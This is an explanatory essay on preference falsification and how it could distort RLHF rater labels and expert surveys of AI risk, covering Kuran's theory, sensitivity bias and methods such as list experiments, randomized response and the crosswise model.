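# Preference falsification in human feedback data and expert surveys on AI risk

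## How rater labels and expert surveys are used in AI alignment

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting one's private preferences because of perceived social pressure. It may occur in two kinds of data that matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend: paid raters' judgments of AI models' outputs, and experts' opinions about the risks of AI.

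Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the country should admit fewer immigrants, and a rater working for a data vendor compares two answers. One lays out the main arguments on each side without taking a side, and the other argues for admitting fewer. The rater marks the first as better. This recorded judgment is called a label, and together with many thousands of others it will shape how the chatbot answers such questions.

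Suppose an AI researcher accepts an invitation to a paid survey on the future of AI. After some questions about dates and milestones, the researcher reaches one about the chance that advances in AI lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and types 5%. The question comes from the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and 1,321 researchers answered it.

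The rater and the researcher may both have answered frankly. But the rater may have preferred the second answer and picked the first because someone at the vendor reviews the work. The researcher may privately think the probability is 30%, or 0.1%, and have entered a figure that colleagues would find reasonable. How much this would matter depends on how the rater's choice and the researcher's estimate are used.

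### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Rater labels became central to chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The method starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers that people wrote. The developer gives this model a prompt and samples two or more answers, which differ because the model picks each word partly by chance. Raters, also called annotators or labelers, compare the answers and mark which is better.

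The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would probably choose. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters do not see these new answers, so the scores depend on what the reward model learned from the raters' earlier comparisons.

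Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, says developers collect comparisons because people can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write the better one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. An early one at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had eight points and no tie, so raters had to pick a side even if they would rather not. Developers also give raters pages of instructions on what to count as helpful, truthful or harmless, and normally keep them private. Lambert notes that in practice almost everyone reduces the graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a reluctant choice counts as much as a firm one.

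The step from choices to scores uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gap.

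Fitting applies the formula in reverse. The developer adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' choices. If 80 of 100 raters chose A over B, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. If ten of those 80 privately preferred B and had marked it instead, the gap would have been the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The developer cannot tell from the labels alone which gap reflects the raters' real preferences.

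A small group of labelers can have a large effect on a model. The standard example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, recounts that its developers relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT models took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, the model they started from. Yet labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. A later method, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When people label those pairs, the method depends just as much on their sincerity.

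### Where human labels still count in 2026

Much of the training that once needed human raters no longer needs them. When a task has a correct answer, a program can check the model's answer and assign the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with rules that checked whether an answer was right and in the required format. Türkoğlu reports that during this training, the model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Developers can also build preference pairs without raters. For example, they can request a description of the ocean twice, once with an added instruction to write only in lowercase, and mark the lowercase version as preferred. Lambert says that in such narrow domains, these automatic pairs can be better than human judgments of quality.

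Sometimes an AI model does the judging. For a study published in August 2025, OpenAI built a model that ranks answers by how well they fit its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Each participant ranked the same four answers to a prompt by personal preference, and OpenAI compared the two rankings to find where the public's preferences differed from the written principles. An AI judge can apply a standard cheaply and often, but someone still has to supply that standard, and in this study human rankings served as a check on it.

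The work left to human raters mostly has no answer key, and much of it concerns safety. Anthropic has workers on data platforms choose between outputs, evaluate safety, and attack the model to find its weaknesses, according to a passage of its Claude Opus 4.8 system card (the testing report released with a model) reproduced by the website ConductAtlas. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors held 133 million chats on the company's human feedback platforms.

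Personalization, or fitting a model's manner to a particular user, depends on human reports almost by definition, since a program cannot look up whether a reply suited the person who asked. Some of these reports come from ordinary users rather than paid raters. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, for example, lists user feedback as a possible part of the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other large use of human reports is evaluation. The company Arena, which began as a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, now sells such comparisons to businesses. Lambert puts its revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year, reached about eight months after the service began.

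The immigration question is among the tasks still left to human raters. In presenting CoVal, a data set of scoring criteria written by members of the public, OpenAI observes that people who judge answers to value-laden questions weigh neutrality against guidance, or caution against helpfulness. Automation has thus taken over the tasks where an insincere label would have been easiest to catch, while the tasks left to people include those where a rater has most reason to wonder what others will think.

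### What an expert survey on AI risk is

Raters judge what a model has just written, while respondents to expert surveys judge what AI might do years from now. The correct answers to the survey questions may never be known, or may be known too late to help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes these surveys as structured questionnaires that ask AI researchers and related experts for probabilities or dates.

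The best-known survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group wrote to around 20,000 people for the 2023 round, everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year. It described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and left out risk, so that worried researchers would not be more likely than others to take part. Respondents were paid for about 15 minutes of work. About 15% of those contacted, 2,778 people, took the survey. The organizers sent most questions to a random fraction of respondents and gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version.

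Other surveys question fewer people in more depth. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that has surveyed its panel repeatedly since June 2025. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and, over the first three rounds, wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. In a Delphi study, a panel answers in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's views between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 international experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks, from inequality to weapons.

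These designs put people in different social situations. Compared with typing a number into an online form, explaining one's reasons in writing to a panel's organizers, or answering again after seeing where the group stands, may make it easier or harder to state an unusual view.

### Who uses the numbers

The most visible use of expert surveys is in the press. In January 2024, a series of headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls. IT Brew (2024) called the 5% an "average estimate", but it is the median; the mean answer to that question was 16.2%. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the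 most advanced systems.

Governments receive expert opinion through reports written for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of AI experts. In 2024, TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* covered a report that the US government had commissioned, and TweakTown reported that more than 200 experts were involved in it. This is a looser form of expert opinion than a poll, and it shows only that such opinion reaches officials; it is harder to tell how much it influences them.

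There is even less evidence that companies use expert surveys. The Delphi panel assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governing bodies such as regulators, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents its ratings as a guide to which risks should come first. Developers could use the ratings that way, but that doesn't mean any have.

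Survey results probably also influence what AI models say about the risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the human researchers' had. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo the training data, including published polls. If so, distortions in experts' survey answers could reappear years later in chatbots' answers to users who ask about the danger.

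Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that most respondents were probably not "performing a careful risk analysis". AI Impacts largely accepts this criticism of the survey's accuracy, but argues that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be deciding. It also says the survey disproves the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

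A survey can refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried even if respondents' predictions are wrong, as long as their answers reflect what they believe. The large survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) covered had a similar aim. Its authors complained that the range of views in the field was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". A survey can correct for this only if the quieter researchers report what they think.

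### The assumption behind both

Rater labels and expert surveys therefore both rest on the assumption that the recorded answer is what the person thinks. The Bradley-Terry formula includes only the scores of the two answers, so it doesn't account for a rater's worry about a reviewer. Taking the median of a survey likewise treats every typed percentage as a belief. In many fields, later events would limit the damage by eventually exposing a wrong diagnosis or a bad sales forecast. But developers and policymakers turn to raters and experts mostly where no such check is available.

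This raises three questions: how much the views that raters and experts record differ from what they privately think, how to detect the difference when people keep their private views to themselves, and which ways of asking reduce it. Researchers have studied these questions for decades in other populations, especially voters, but have seldom studied them directly in raters or AI experts.

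## What preference falsification is, and when to expect it

Preference falsification occurs when social pressure makes a person's public preference differ from their private one. The public preference is the one they convey to others, and Kuran defines the private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot. Kuran introduced the term in a 1987 article, "Chameleon Voters and Public Choice", and used it to explain political upheavals in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989).

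The pressure can come from social norms as well as from a dictator. The economists Duffy and Lafky (2021) imagine a bar where every customer secretly wants a piña colada but orders beer, because beer is the acceptable drink. The stakes were higher in Iran before the 1979 revolution. Kuran recounts that some senior officials disliked the Shah's lavish celebration of 2,500 years of Persian monarchy, but said so only to family and close friends.

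Kuran also distinguishes private opinion, the distribution of private preferences in a population, from public opinion, the distribution of the preferences people display. In everyday speech, "public opinion" can mean either. An anonymous poll tries to measure private opinion, while a show of hands measures public opinion. Rater labels and expert surveys can fall in between, because raters may suspect that an employer can trace their choices, and experts have to trust a promise of confidentiality.

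### Misreporting a belief

A rater's choice between two answers may express a preference, but an expert's estimate of the probability of human extinction expresses a belief. Kuran uses the term "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one knows or believes under perceived social pressure. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he treats it mainly as a way to support preference falsification. For example, someone who pretends to favor trade quotas has to cite facts that support quotas and keep quiet about the rest.

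By the same logic, a researcher who hides a wish for strict AI regulation has a reason to report a low probability of disaster, since a colleague who heard "30%" might guess that the researcher wants regulation. A researcher with no views on regulation might also lower the number to avoid sounding hysterical. Both would be falsifying knowledge, because they would be misreporting a belief on account of how others might react.

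Kuran worries most about how such statements affect other people's beliefs. Nobody can investigate every question alone, so people base many of their beliefs on what others say in public. Suppose senior researchers understate a risk for years, and a student reads their work and sincerely adopts their low estimate. The student will give the same estimate in a public talk and in a secret ballot, so comparing the two answers would not reveal that the belief rests on other people's falsification.

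### Telling it apart from its neighbors

A useful test is whether the person would answer differently if nobody could ever learn who gave the answer.

Self-censorship means withholding a view, as when a researcher skips a survey question about extinction risk. If she answers 5% when she thinks the risk is 30%, she is falsifying her view. A questionnaire's designer can unintentionally turn self-censorship into falsification. For example, if a rater can't skip a question and the scale has no option for a tie, like Anthropic's early one, the rater must either reveal a preference or fake one.

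Strategic voting can also produce an answer that differs from the person's preference. A voter who likes candidate A best may vote for B in a closed booth because A cannot win. This is not preference falsification, because nobody is watching. Kuran's definition of a private preference therefore works only if we imagine a ballot cast sincerely. Better anonymity would not prevent the equivalent in an expert survey, where a respondent enters 60% on an anonymous form in the hope of frightening legislators.

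One case in Kuran's account of the Iranian revolution is harder to classify. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the opposition, was telling the public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but he told close associates that the Shah would survive. Khomeini was misreporting a forecast, but he seems to have done it more to win supporters than to avoid disapproval, which makes it closer to strategic voting.

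A charitable lie is not preference falsification. Kuran gives the example of withholding bad news from a terminally ill person, which he excludes because the speaker isn't hiding a wish of their own. Similarly, a parent who works in AI and is privately worried might say "of course not" when their child asks whether AI will kill everyone. The parent wants to comfort the child and isn't trying to influence what the child thinks of them.

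Self-deception is the hardest related concept to classify. A researcher who has built AI systems for twenty years may have talked himself into thinking that the danger is negligible. He would give the same answer in a secret ballot, so by Kuran's definition he isn't falsifying anything. But psychologists count self-deception as a form of socially desirable responding, the tendency to answer in ways that make one look good. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divides this tendency into impression management, in which people knowingly adjust their answers for an audience, and self-deception, in which they believe their own flattering answers. A rater who tells the vendor that she reads every output to the end, knowing that she skims, is managing an impression. If she skims but sincerely thinks she is thorough, she is deceiving herself. Removing the audience should reduce impression management,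 but there is little reason to expect it to correct self-deception.

### What a person weighs

Someone deciding what to say might care about three things: what will happen as a result, how others will treat a person with that view, and the discomfort of being untrue to oneself. In his 1989 model Kuran drops the outcome. One citizen among millions has almost no influence on who governs, he reasons, so each person takes the political result as given and weighs only reputation against integrity:

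V(y | x) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

Here x is the private preference, running from 0 for the government's position to 1 for the opposition's, and y is the public preference. R is the reward from being known to hold y. N is the satisfaction of being true to oneself, which is greatest when y equals x. Kuran assumes that each side's supporters reward one another with companionship and a sense of importance, so the reward for joining a side grows with its share of public support. He also assumes, for simplicity, that everyone backs one side or the other, since a position in between earns no reward from either.

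The integrity term separates Kuran's theory from an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people move to whichever side benefits them more. Many of the Shah's supporters did change sides as his fall became likely, but not all at once, and some stayed loyal at great risk even after he had lost power. Kuran's explanation is that the people who most preferred the Shah found it hardest to pretend otherwise. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he made the same point about the regime's opponents, saying that people dislike falsifying their preferences.

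If nobody can connect an answer to the person who gave it, R is the same for every answer, and the best choice is y = x. The model therefore predicts that people will answer honestly when they believe they are anonymous. But the model leaves out any effect the answer has on the outcome, which is less safe for AI data than for national politics. One respondent among the 1,321 who answered the extinction question in the 2023 survey could barely move the median. A member of a small expert panel, or one of the roughly 40 labelers behind InstructGPT, might reasonably expect to affect the result, and so could have a reason to shade an answer even when anonymous.

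### How one person can set off a cascade

The model also implies that each person has a threshold, the share of others who must speak out before that person does. Let S be the share of people publicly opposing the government. Suppose the reward for joining either side equals that side's share of support plus the same constant, and that integrity falls one for one with the distance between x and y. Leaving out the constant, backing the government yields (1 − S) + (1 − x), and backing the opposition yields S + x. The opposition is at least as attractive once S reaches 1 − x, so someone with a private preference of 0.8 speaks out when 20% of the population already has.

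Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies this reasoning to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments. The usual illustration has ten people, whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person at 0 dissents regardless of what anyone else does, but each of the others will dissent only if at least 20% already do, so open dissent stays at 10%.

Now suppose the police mistreat one of the two people at 20%, and her threshold falls to 10%. She speaks out, which raises dissent to 20%. The second person at 20% then joins her and raises it to 30%, which is enough for the next person, and so on until dissent reaches 90% and only the person at 100% has not spoken out. If the second person's threshold had been 30%, the same mistreatment would have raised dissent only to 20%.

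The simple payoffs above imply that five of the ten people privately lean toward the opposition at the start, and that four of those five hide it. At the end, nine people publicly oppose the government, but three of them privately lean toward it. So the cascade has revealed the four who were pretending and led three others to start. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments so often turn on people who marched for them. Those governments have good reason to suspect that some of their supporters are pretending.

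A sudden increase in apparent candor is therefore hard to interpret. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports recent conversations in which people said they had never liked diversity programs but couldn't say so until now. Some of them may have been falsifying their preferences before, while others may be falsifying them now that the fashion has changed.

A low level of open dissent is just as hard to interpret. If one person in a group of ten dissents openly, the other nine might all have thresholds of 20%, so that a second dissenter would bring in everyone else, or they might all have thresholds of 100% and never join.

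### Does the theory only explain the past?

One objection is that nobody observes thresholds in advance, so a theorist can choose thresholds to fit any revolution, or any failure to revolt, after the fact. Kuran's 1989 article examined three completed revolutions, the French, Russian and Iranian. It came out in April, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, and offered no forecast for Eastern Europe. Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* gave a similar explanation for the Arab protests that began in Tunisia, but only after they had spread.

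Kuran replies that the theory predicts surprise. If people hide their discontent, spies, rulers and even the opposition will misjudge how close a government is to collapse. The CIA judged the Shah's position very secure 16 months before he fell. In December 1978, weeks before the Shah left, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take their leader in when his French visa ran out.

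After a revolution, people come forward with old grievances, some of them exaggerated, and historians construct an account in which it was bound to happen. Kuran draws on experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew how something had turned out overestimated what they would have known beforehand. Training reduced the error but did not remove it. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), Kuran adds that a theory that accurately predicted future revolutions, including their timing, would refute his claim.

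That is only a weak test, because revolutions could be unpredictable for many reasons. The French sociologist François Chazel gives the unpredictability thesis some credit partly because it is so uncertain whether people will mobilize at all, but that uncertainty would exist even if everyone spoke frankly. To support Kuran's explanation in particular, one would want measurements of private opinion taken before an uprising. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book, complained that the case studies make little use of the formal model, and suggested that political scientists could estimate public and private opinion separately for the crucial weeks.

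Some governments did collect opinion data but did not share it. *Now out of Never* cites a Czechoslovak government bulletin on public opinion, with a reminder to researchers that it was "not meant for the public", not even for their friends. In 1989 Kuran hoped that work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, might make it possible to track hidden discontent. But he pointed out that announcing a high risk of revolution might start one or prompt the government to prevent it.

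For raters and AI experts, the important claim is that people misreport their views when they think others can see those views and punish them for it. A researcher can test this by asking the same question with and without an audience, which is easier than testing a prediction of sudden change.

### Four conditions

Such checks are more informative with an idea of where to look. The political scientists Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, list four conditions for a question's sensitivity to distort a person's answer. All of them must hold:

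1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning some person or organization whose reaction matters. This can be the respondent's own self.
2. The respondent believes the referent can infer the answer, at least approximately.
3. The respondent believes the referent prefers a particular answer, or prefers no answer at all.
4. The respondent expects that failing to give it will have a cost, for the respondent or for someone else. The cost can be embarrassment, a fine or violence.

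All of these conditions except having someone in mind concern what the respondent believes, and those beliefs can be wrong. A rater who is convinced that a supervisor reads every label meets the second condition even if nobody reads them. People who take the same survey can also imagine quite different audiences. Blair and colleagues found that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries, varied widely in who they thought sponsored it.

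People who sell their votes might hide it from interviewers because they fear prosecution or being thought poor or immoral. In the Philippines, however, asking people directly about vote selling seems to produce little bias. One researcher guesses that this is because vote selling is common there and the authorities rarely enforce the law against it, so people risk little by admitting it.

For the rater in the immigration example, the referent might be a reviewer at the vendor who can see the choice, seems to want the neutral answer, and can stop sending work. All four conditions could easily hold. For the researcher typing 5% into an online form, colleagues are an obvious referent, but they will see only the combined results, so the second condition fails unless the researcher doubts the promise of confidentiality. If the same researcher gives a number on a conference panel, colleagues hear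 it and the second condition holds. The direction of the pressure may still be unclear. A co-author who works on AI safety may expect a high number and an employer a low one, and the answer will then depend on which of them the researcher has in mind.

Blair and colleagues write that sensitivity bias occurs "if and only if" all four conditions hold. The "only if" is convincing, but the "if" is too strong. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 5%, and whose colleagues would punish any other answer, meets all four conditions and can still answer truthfully. Kuran's integrity term also allows for people who expect to be punished for stating their real views and state them anyway, as the Shah's last supporters did. The conditions are therefore more useful for ruling bias out than for proving it is present.

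### Sensitivity bias

To express the distortion as a number, Blair and colleagues take a question with a yes-or-no answer. Let D*ᵢ be 1 if the true answer for person i is yes and 0 if it is no, and let Dᵢ be what the person says when asked directly. Write π* for the share of people whose true answer is yes, and π for the share of yes answers among those who respond. Sensitivity bias is the difference:

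δ = π − π*

This applies when the gap arises because the question is sensitive. Someone who can't remember whether they voted may also answer wrongly, but that is an ordinary error. A positive δ means people overreport, and a negative δ means they underreport.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10%, but 60 of those 300 deny it when asked. Then the reported share π is 24%, the true share π* is 30%, and the difference δ is −6 percentage points. If those 60 skip the question instead, 240 of the 940 who respond say yes, or about 25.5%, and δ is about −4.5 points. Self-censorship can therefore distort the result even when nobody says anything false.

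But δ can also be zero when many people falsify. If 60 worried researchers deny their concern and 60 unworried ones profess it, the survey will still show the correct 30%, although 120 people have misreported their views. Calculating δ separately for groups under different pressures, such as company employees and academics, may reveal misreporting that cancels out in the overall figure. δ also covers more than Kuran's term does. Blair and colleagues allow the social referent to be oneself, so they include answers that people give to avoid admitting something even privately. Such answers would be the same in a secret ballot, so they would not count as falsification under Kuran's test. In their review of surveys of other populations, Blair and colleagues found that the bias was typically smaller than 10 percentage points.

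All of this assumes that each person has a single true answer. Blair and colleagues state explicitly that D*ᵢ must exist and have one value, and Kuran makes a similar assumption when he takes x as given. The assumption is reasonable for a question such as whether someone sold a vote. It is less safe for a rater choosing between two poems of about equal merit, or for a researcher who had never put a number on human extinction before taking the survey. The assumption fails if the person has no view, however readily they answer. It also fails if they have several, for instance 2% when reasoning from past technologies and 20% when reasoning from the pace of recent progress. Such a researcher might report 2% to skeptical colleagues and 20% to worried ones without hiding anything.

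## How hidden answers are measured, and how large the gap usually is

Researchers can measure π, the reported share, by asking people directly. The true share, π*, is harder to measure because some people may hide their real answers. Most methods for estimating π* let each respondent conceal their own answer in a way that still allows the researcher to estimate the share for the whole group.

### The list experiment

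Political scientists mostly use the list experiment, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in a 1984 dissertation. Respondents report how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones.

Suppose a pollster wants to know how many AI researchers favor a halt to training more powerful systems. She randomly splits 1,000 of them into two groups of 500. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have taught an undergraduate course". The treatment group sees the same four plus "I favor a halt to training more powerful AI systems". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true, so someone who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three.

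Because the researchers received their lists at random, the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both groups. Suppose the control group averages 2.10 items and the treatment group 2.45. The extra 0.35 items per person must come from the fifth statement, so about 35% of the researchers favor a halt. If only 25% say so when she asks directly, δ is 25 − 35, or −10 points. If nobody falsely claims to favor a halt, 10 of every 35 supporters deny it when asked directly.

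Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The control list had four ordinary campaign experiences, such as meeting a politician. One treatment list added receiving money from a party or politician, and another added voting for someone because of such money. The list and the direct question gave similar estimates of how many people received money, but the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many voted for someone because of it. Respondents seem to have been willing to admit taking the money but less willing to admit that it influenced their vote.

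### How a list can mislead

The subtraction works only if including the sensitive statement doesn't change people's answers to the other statements. Survey researchers call such a change a design effect. For example, a respondent who reads the statement about a halt might grow wary of the whole survey and count fewer of the harmless statements, which would make support for a halt look too low.

Some design effects can be detected in the counts people report. Adding an item should either raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged. The share of people who report at most two items on the longer list should therefore be no lower than the share who report at most one on the shorter list, and no higher than the share who report at most two on it. Of the 166 list experiments that Blair and colleagues could check, 160 passed a test for design effects. They acknowledge that researchers may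 not have published some of the experiments that failed.

The method also assumes that people count the sensitive item when it is true of them, known as the "no liars" assumption. This is most likely to fail when all or none of the harmless statements are true of someone. If all four are true of a researcher who favors a halt, the honest answer is "five", which gives her away, so she may say "four". If only the sensitive item is true of her, she may feel just as exposed and say "zero". This may have happened in a survey of 2,270 adults in Dar es Salaam (Bogler, Francis and colleagues, 2026, *Addressing sensitivity bias in survey questions on sexual behaviour, sexual health*). On the list about same-sex relations, which are a crime in Tanzania, 20.8% of respondents reported zero items. Designers try to prevent this by including one statement that nearly everyone will accept and another that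 nearly everyone will reject.

Both kinds of evasion make the hidden group look smaller than it is, but carelessness can make it look larger. If inattentive people pick a number at random from the available range, they average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five. That difference of 0.5 would make it look as if half of them held the view.

A stricter check uses people who admit to the sensitive item when asked directly. Among them, the treatment group should report exactly one more item than the control group on average. Bogler and colleagues ran this test on ten sensitive topics, and the data failed it on all ten. They still think their lists reveal some hidden answers, but warn against reading much into the exact size of the estimates.

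Even a perfect list does nothing about self-deception, because it cannot hide an answer from the person giving it.

### What privacy costs in precision

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of the error that comes from chance in sampling and random assignment. If the number of items people report has a variance of 1 in both groups, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 500 is

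√(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval around the pollster's 35% therefore runs from about 23% to 47%, and it includes the 25% who admitted the view directly. Her gap of 10 points could be an accident. With 200 researchers instead of 1,000, the standard error is about 14 points and the interval runs from 7% to 63%.

A direct question to 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A list experiment is noisier because only half the sample sees the sensitive item and the harmless items add variation. For typical lists, Blair and colleagues estimate that the variance is about 14 times that of a direct question, so a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question to 2,000.

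The choice is thus between a precise answer that may be biased and an unbiased one that may be far off by chance. A common way to compare them is the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. By this standard, a list experiment beats a direct question when

δ² + variance of the direct estimate > variance of the list estimate

According to the *Errata* to the article by Blair and colleagues, a direct question will usually be more accurate than a list experiment, even though some people lie, unless the bias exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 people or 3.9 points with 2,000. For a study of 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, it must exceed 16 points. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues analyzed, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

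A double list experiment recovers some of the lost precision. Everyone answers two lists, one of which includes the sensitive item, so the whole sample sees it. Lépine, Treibich and D'Exelle (2020), in *Nothing but the truth*, used this design to study condom use among sex workers in Senegal and violence by partners in Burkina Faso. It cut their standard errors by about 40%, and the two lists gave similar estimates.

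### Warner's spinner

An older approach, randomized response, uses chance to disguise each answer. S. L. Warner proposed it in 1965, and QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys* derives it step by step. Respondents belong either to group A, who hold the sensitive view, or to group B, who do not. Out of the interviewer's sight, each respondent spins a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B otherwise, then says only whether it points to their own group.

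A "yes" can come from a member of A whose spinner landed on A, or from a member of B whose spinner landed on B. If π* is the true share in group A, the expected share of yes answers, λ, is

λ = π*p + (1 − π*)(1 − p) = (2p − 1)π* + (1 − p)

Solving for π* gives Warner's estimator:

π* = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 42% of people say yes, the estimate is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/0.4, or 30%. A fair spinner (p = 0.5) would be useless because half of the respondents would say yes whatever they think, and the denominator would be zero.

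The observed share of yes answers among n people has variance λ(1 − λ)/n. The estimator divides that share by 2p − 1, so its variance is λ(1 − λ)/[n(2p − 1)²]. Substituting for λ splits this into two parts:

variance = π*(1 − π*)/n + p(1 − p)/[n(2p − 1)²]

If people answered a direct question honestly, the variance would have only the first part, and the spinner adds the second. In the example with 1,000 people, this raises the standard error from 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. Setting p at 0.9 would lower it to 1.9 but reduce privacy. Someone who says yes has a 50% chance of belonging to group A when p is 0.7, compared with 30% for a random respondent. That chance rises to 79% when p is 0.9, which would give a nervous respondent good reason to lie.

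Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many people would lie without the spinner. QuantEcon gives an example in which 60% of the population belongs to group A and one in ten of them denies it when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents and p at 0.7, the spinner's mean squared error is 40% of the direct question's. With p at 0.6, it is 62% higher than the direct question's. The calculation assumes that everyone with a spinner follows the rules and tells the truth.

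### The crosswise question

The crosswise model replaces the spinner with a fact about the respondent that the researcher doesn't know, but whose frequency in the population is known. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) gives an example from Costa Rica. Respondents read one statement about being willing to bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket, and another saying that their mother was born in October, November or December. They then say either that both or neither are true, or that exactly one is.

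Warner's formula applies unchanged, with p as the share of people whose mothers were born in those months. If p is 0.25 and 65% answer "both or neither", the estimate is (0.65 + 0.25 − 1)/(−0.5), or 20%. Neither answer is obviously safer, so a respondent who wants to hide something has no clear way to choose between them.

The question is confusing, though, and people who can't be bothered with it may choose at random. Half of them will then pick "both or neither", and the formula converts a share of 50% into an estimate of 50%, whatever p is. The result is a weighted average:

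estimate = (attentive share × π*) + (careless share × 0.5)

Suppose 5% of people would pay a bribe, all of them admit it when asked directly, and 20% of respondents answer the crosswise question carelessly. The crosswise formula returns 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that nearly two-thirds of the bribers had hidden it when asked directly. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that between 12% and 30% of people answer crosswise questions carelessly.

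Their remedy is to ask a second question in the same format about something practically nobody has done, such as paying a bribe to move up the waiting list for an organ transplant. The researcher uses the apparent share of bribers to estimate how many people are answering at random, then corrects the first estimate accordingly. The correction assumes that people are equally careless on both questions and split evenly between the two answers when they guess. Atsusaka and Stevenson reexamined published crosswise studies and found that many would no longer show a significant difference from direct questioning if at least 20% of their respondents had been careless.

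### A test on online workers

In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) studied these methods in a population close to paid raters. They analyzed 6,152 workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small paid tasks. Some of the workers could win $2 by correctly predicting a die roll. They kept the prediction to themselves, so they could falsely claim to have been right without being caught. One in six should win by luck, and Höglinger and Jann calculated from the surplus of winners that about 25% had cheated.

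The survey then asked the workers whether they had reported honestly. When asked directly, only 10% of the cheaters admitted cheating, even though they had been told that the answers would not affect anyone's pay. Two variants of randomized response did no better, within the margin of error. The crosswise question got almost 30% of cheaters to admit it, but it also classified about 11% of the honest workers as cheaters. Random answers from roughly a fifth of the workers would be enough to produce that many false confessions.

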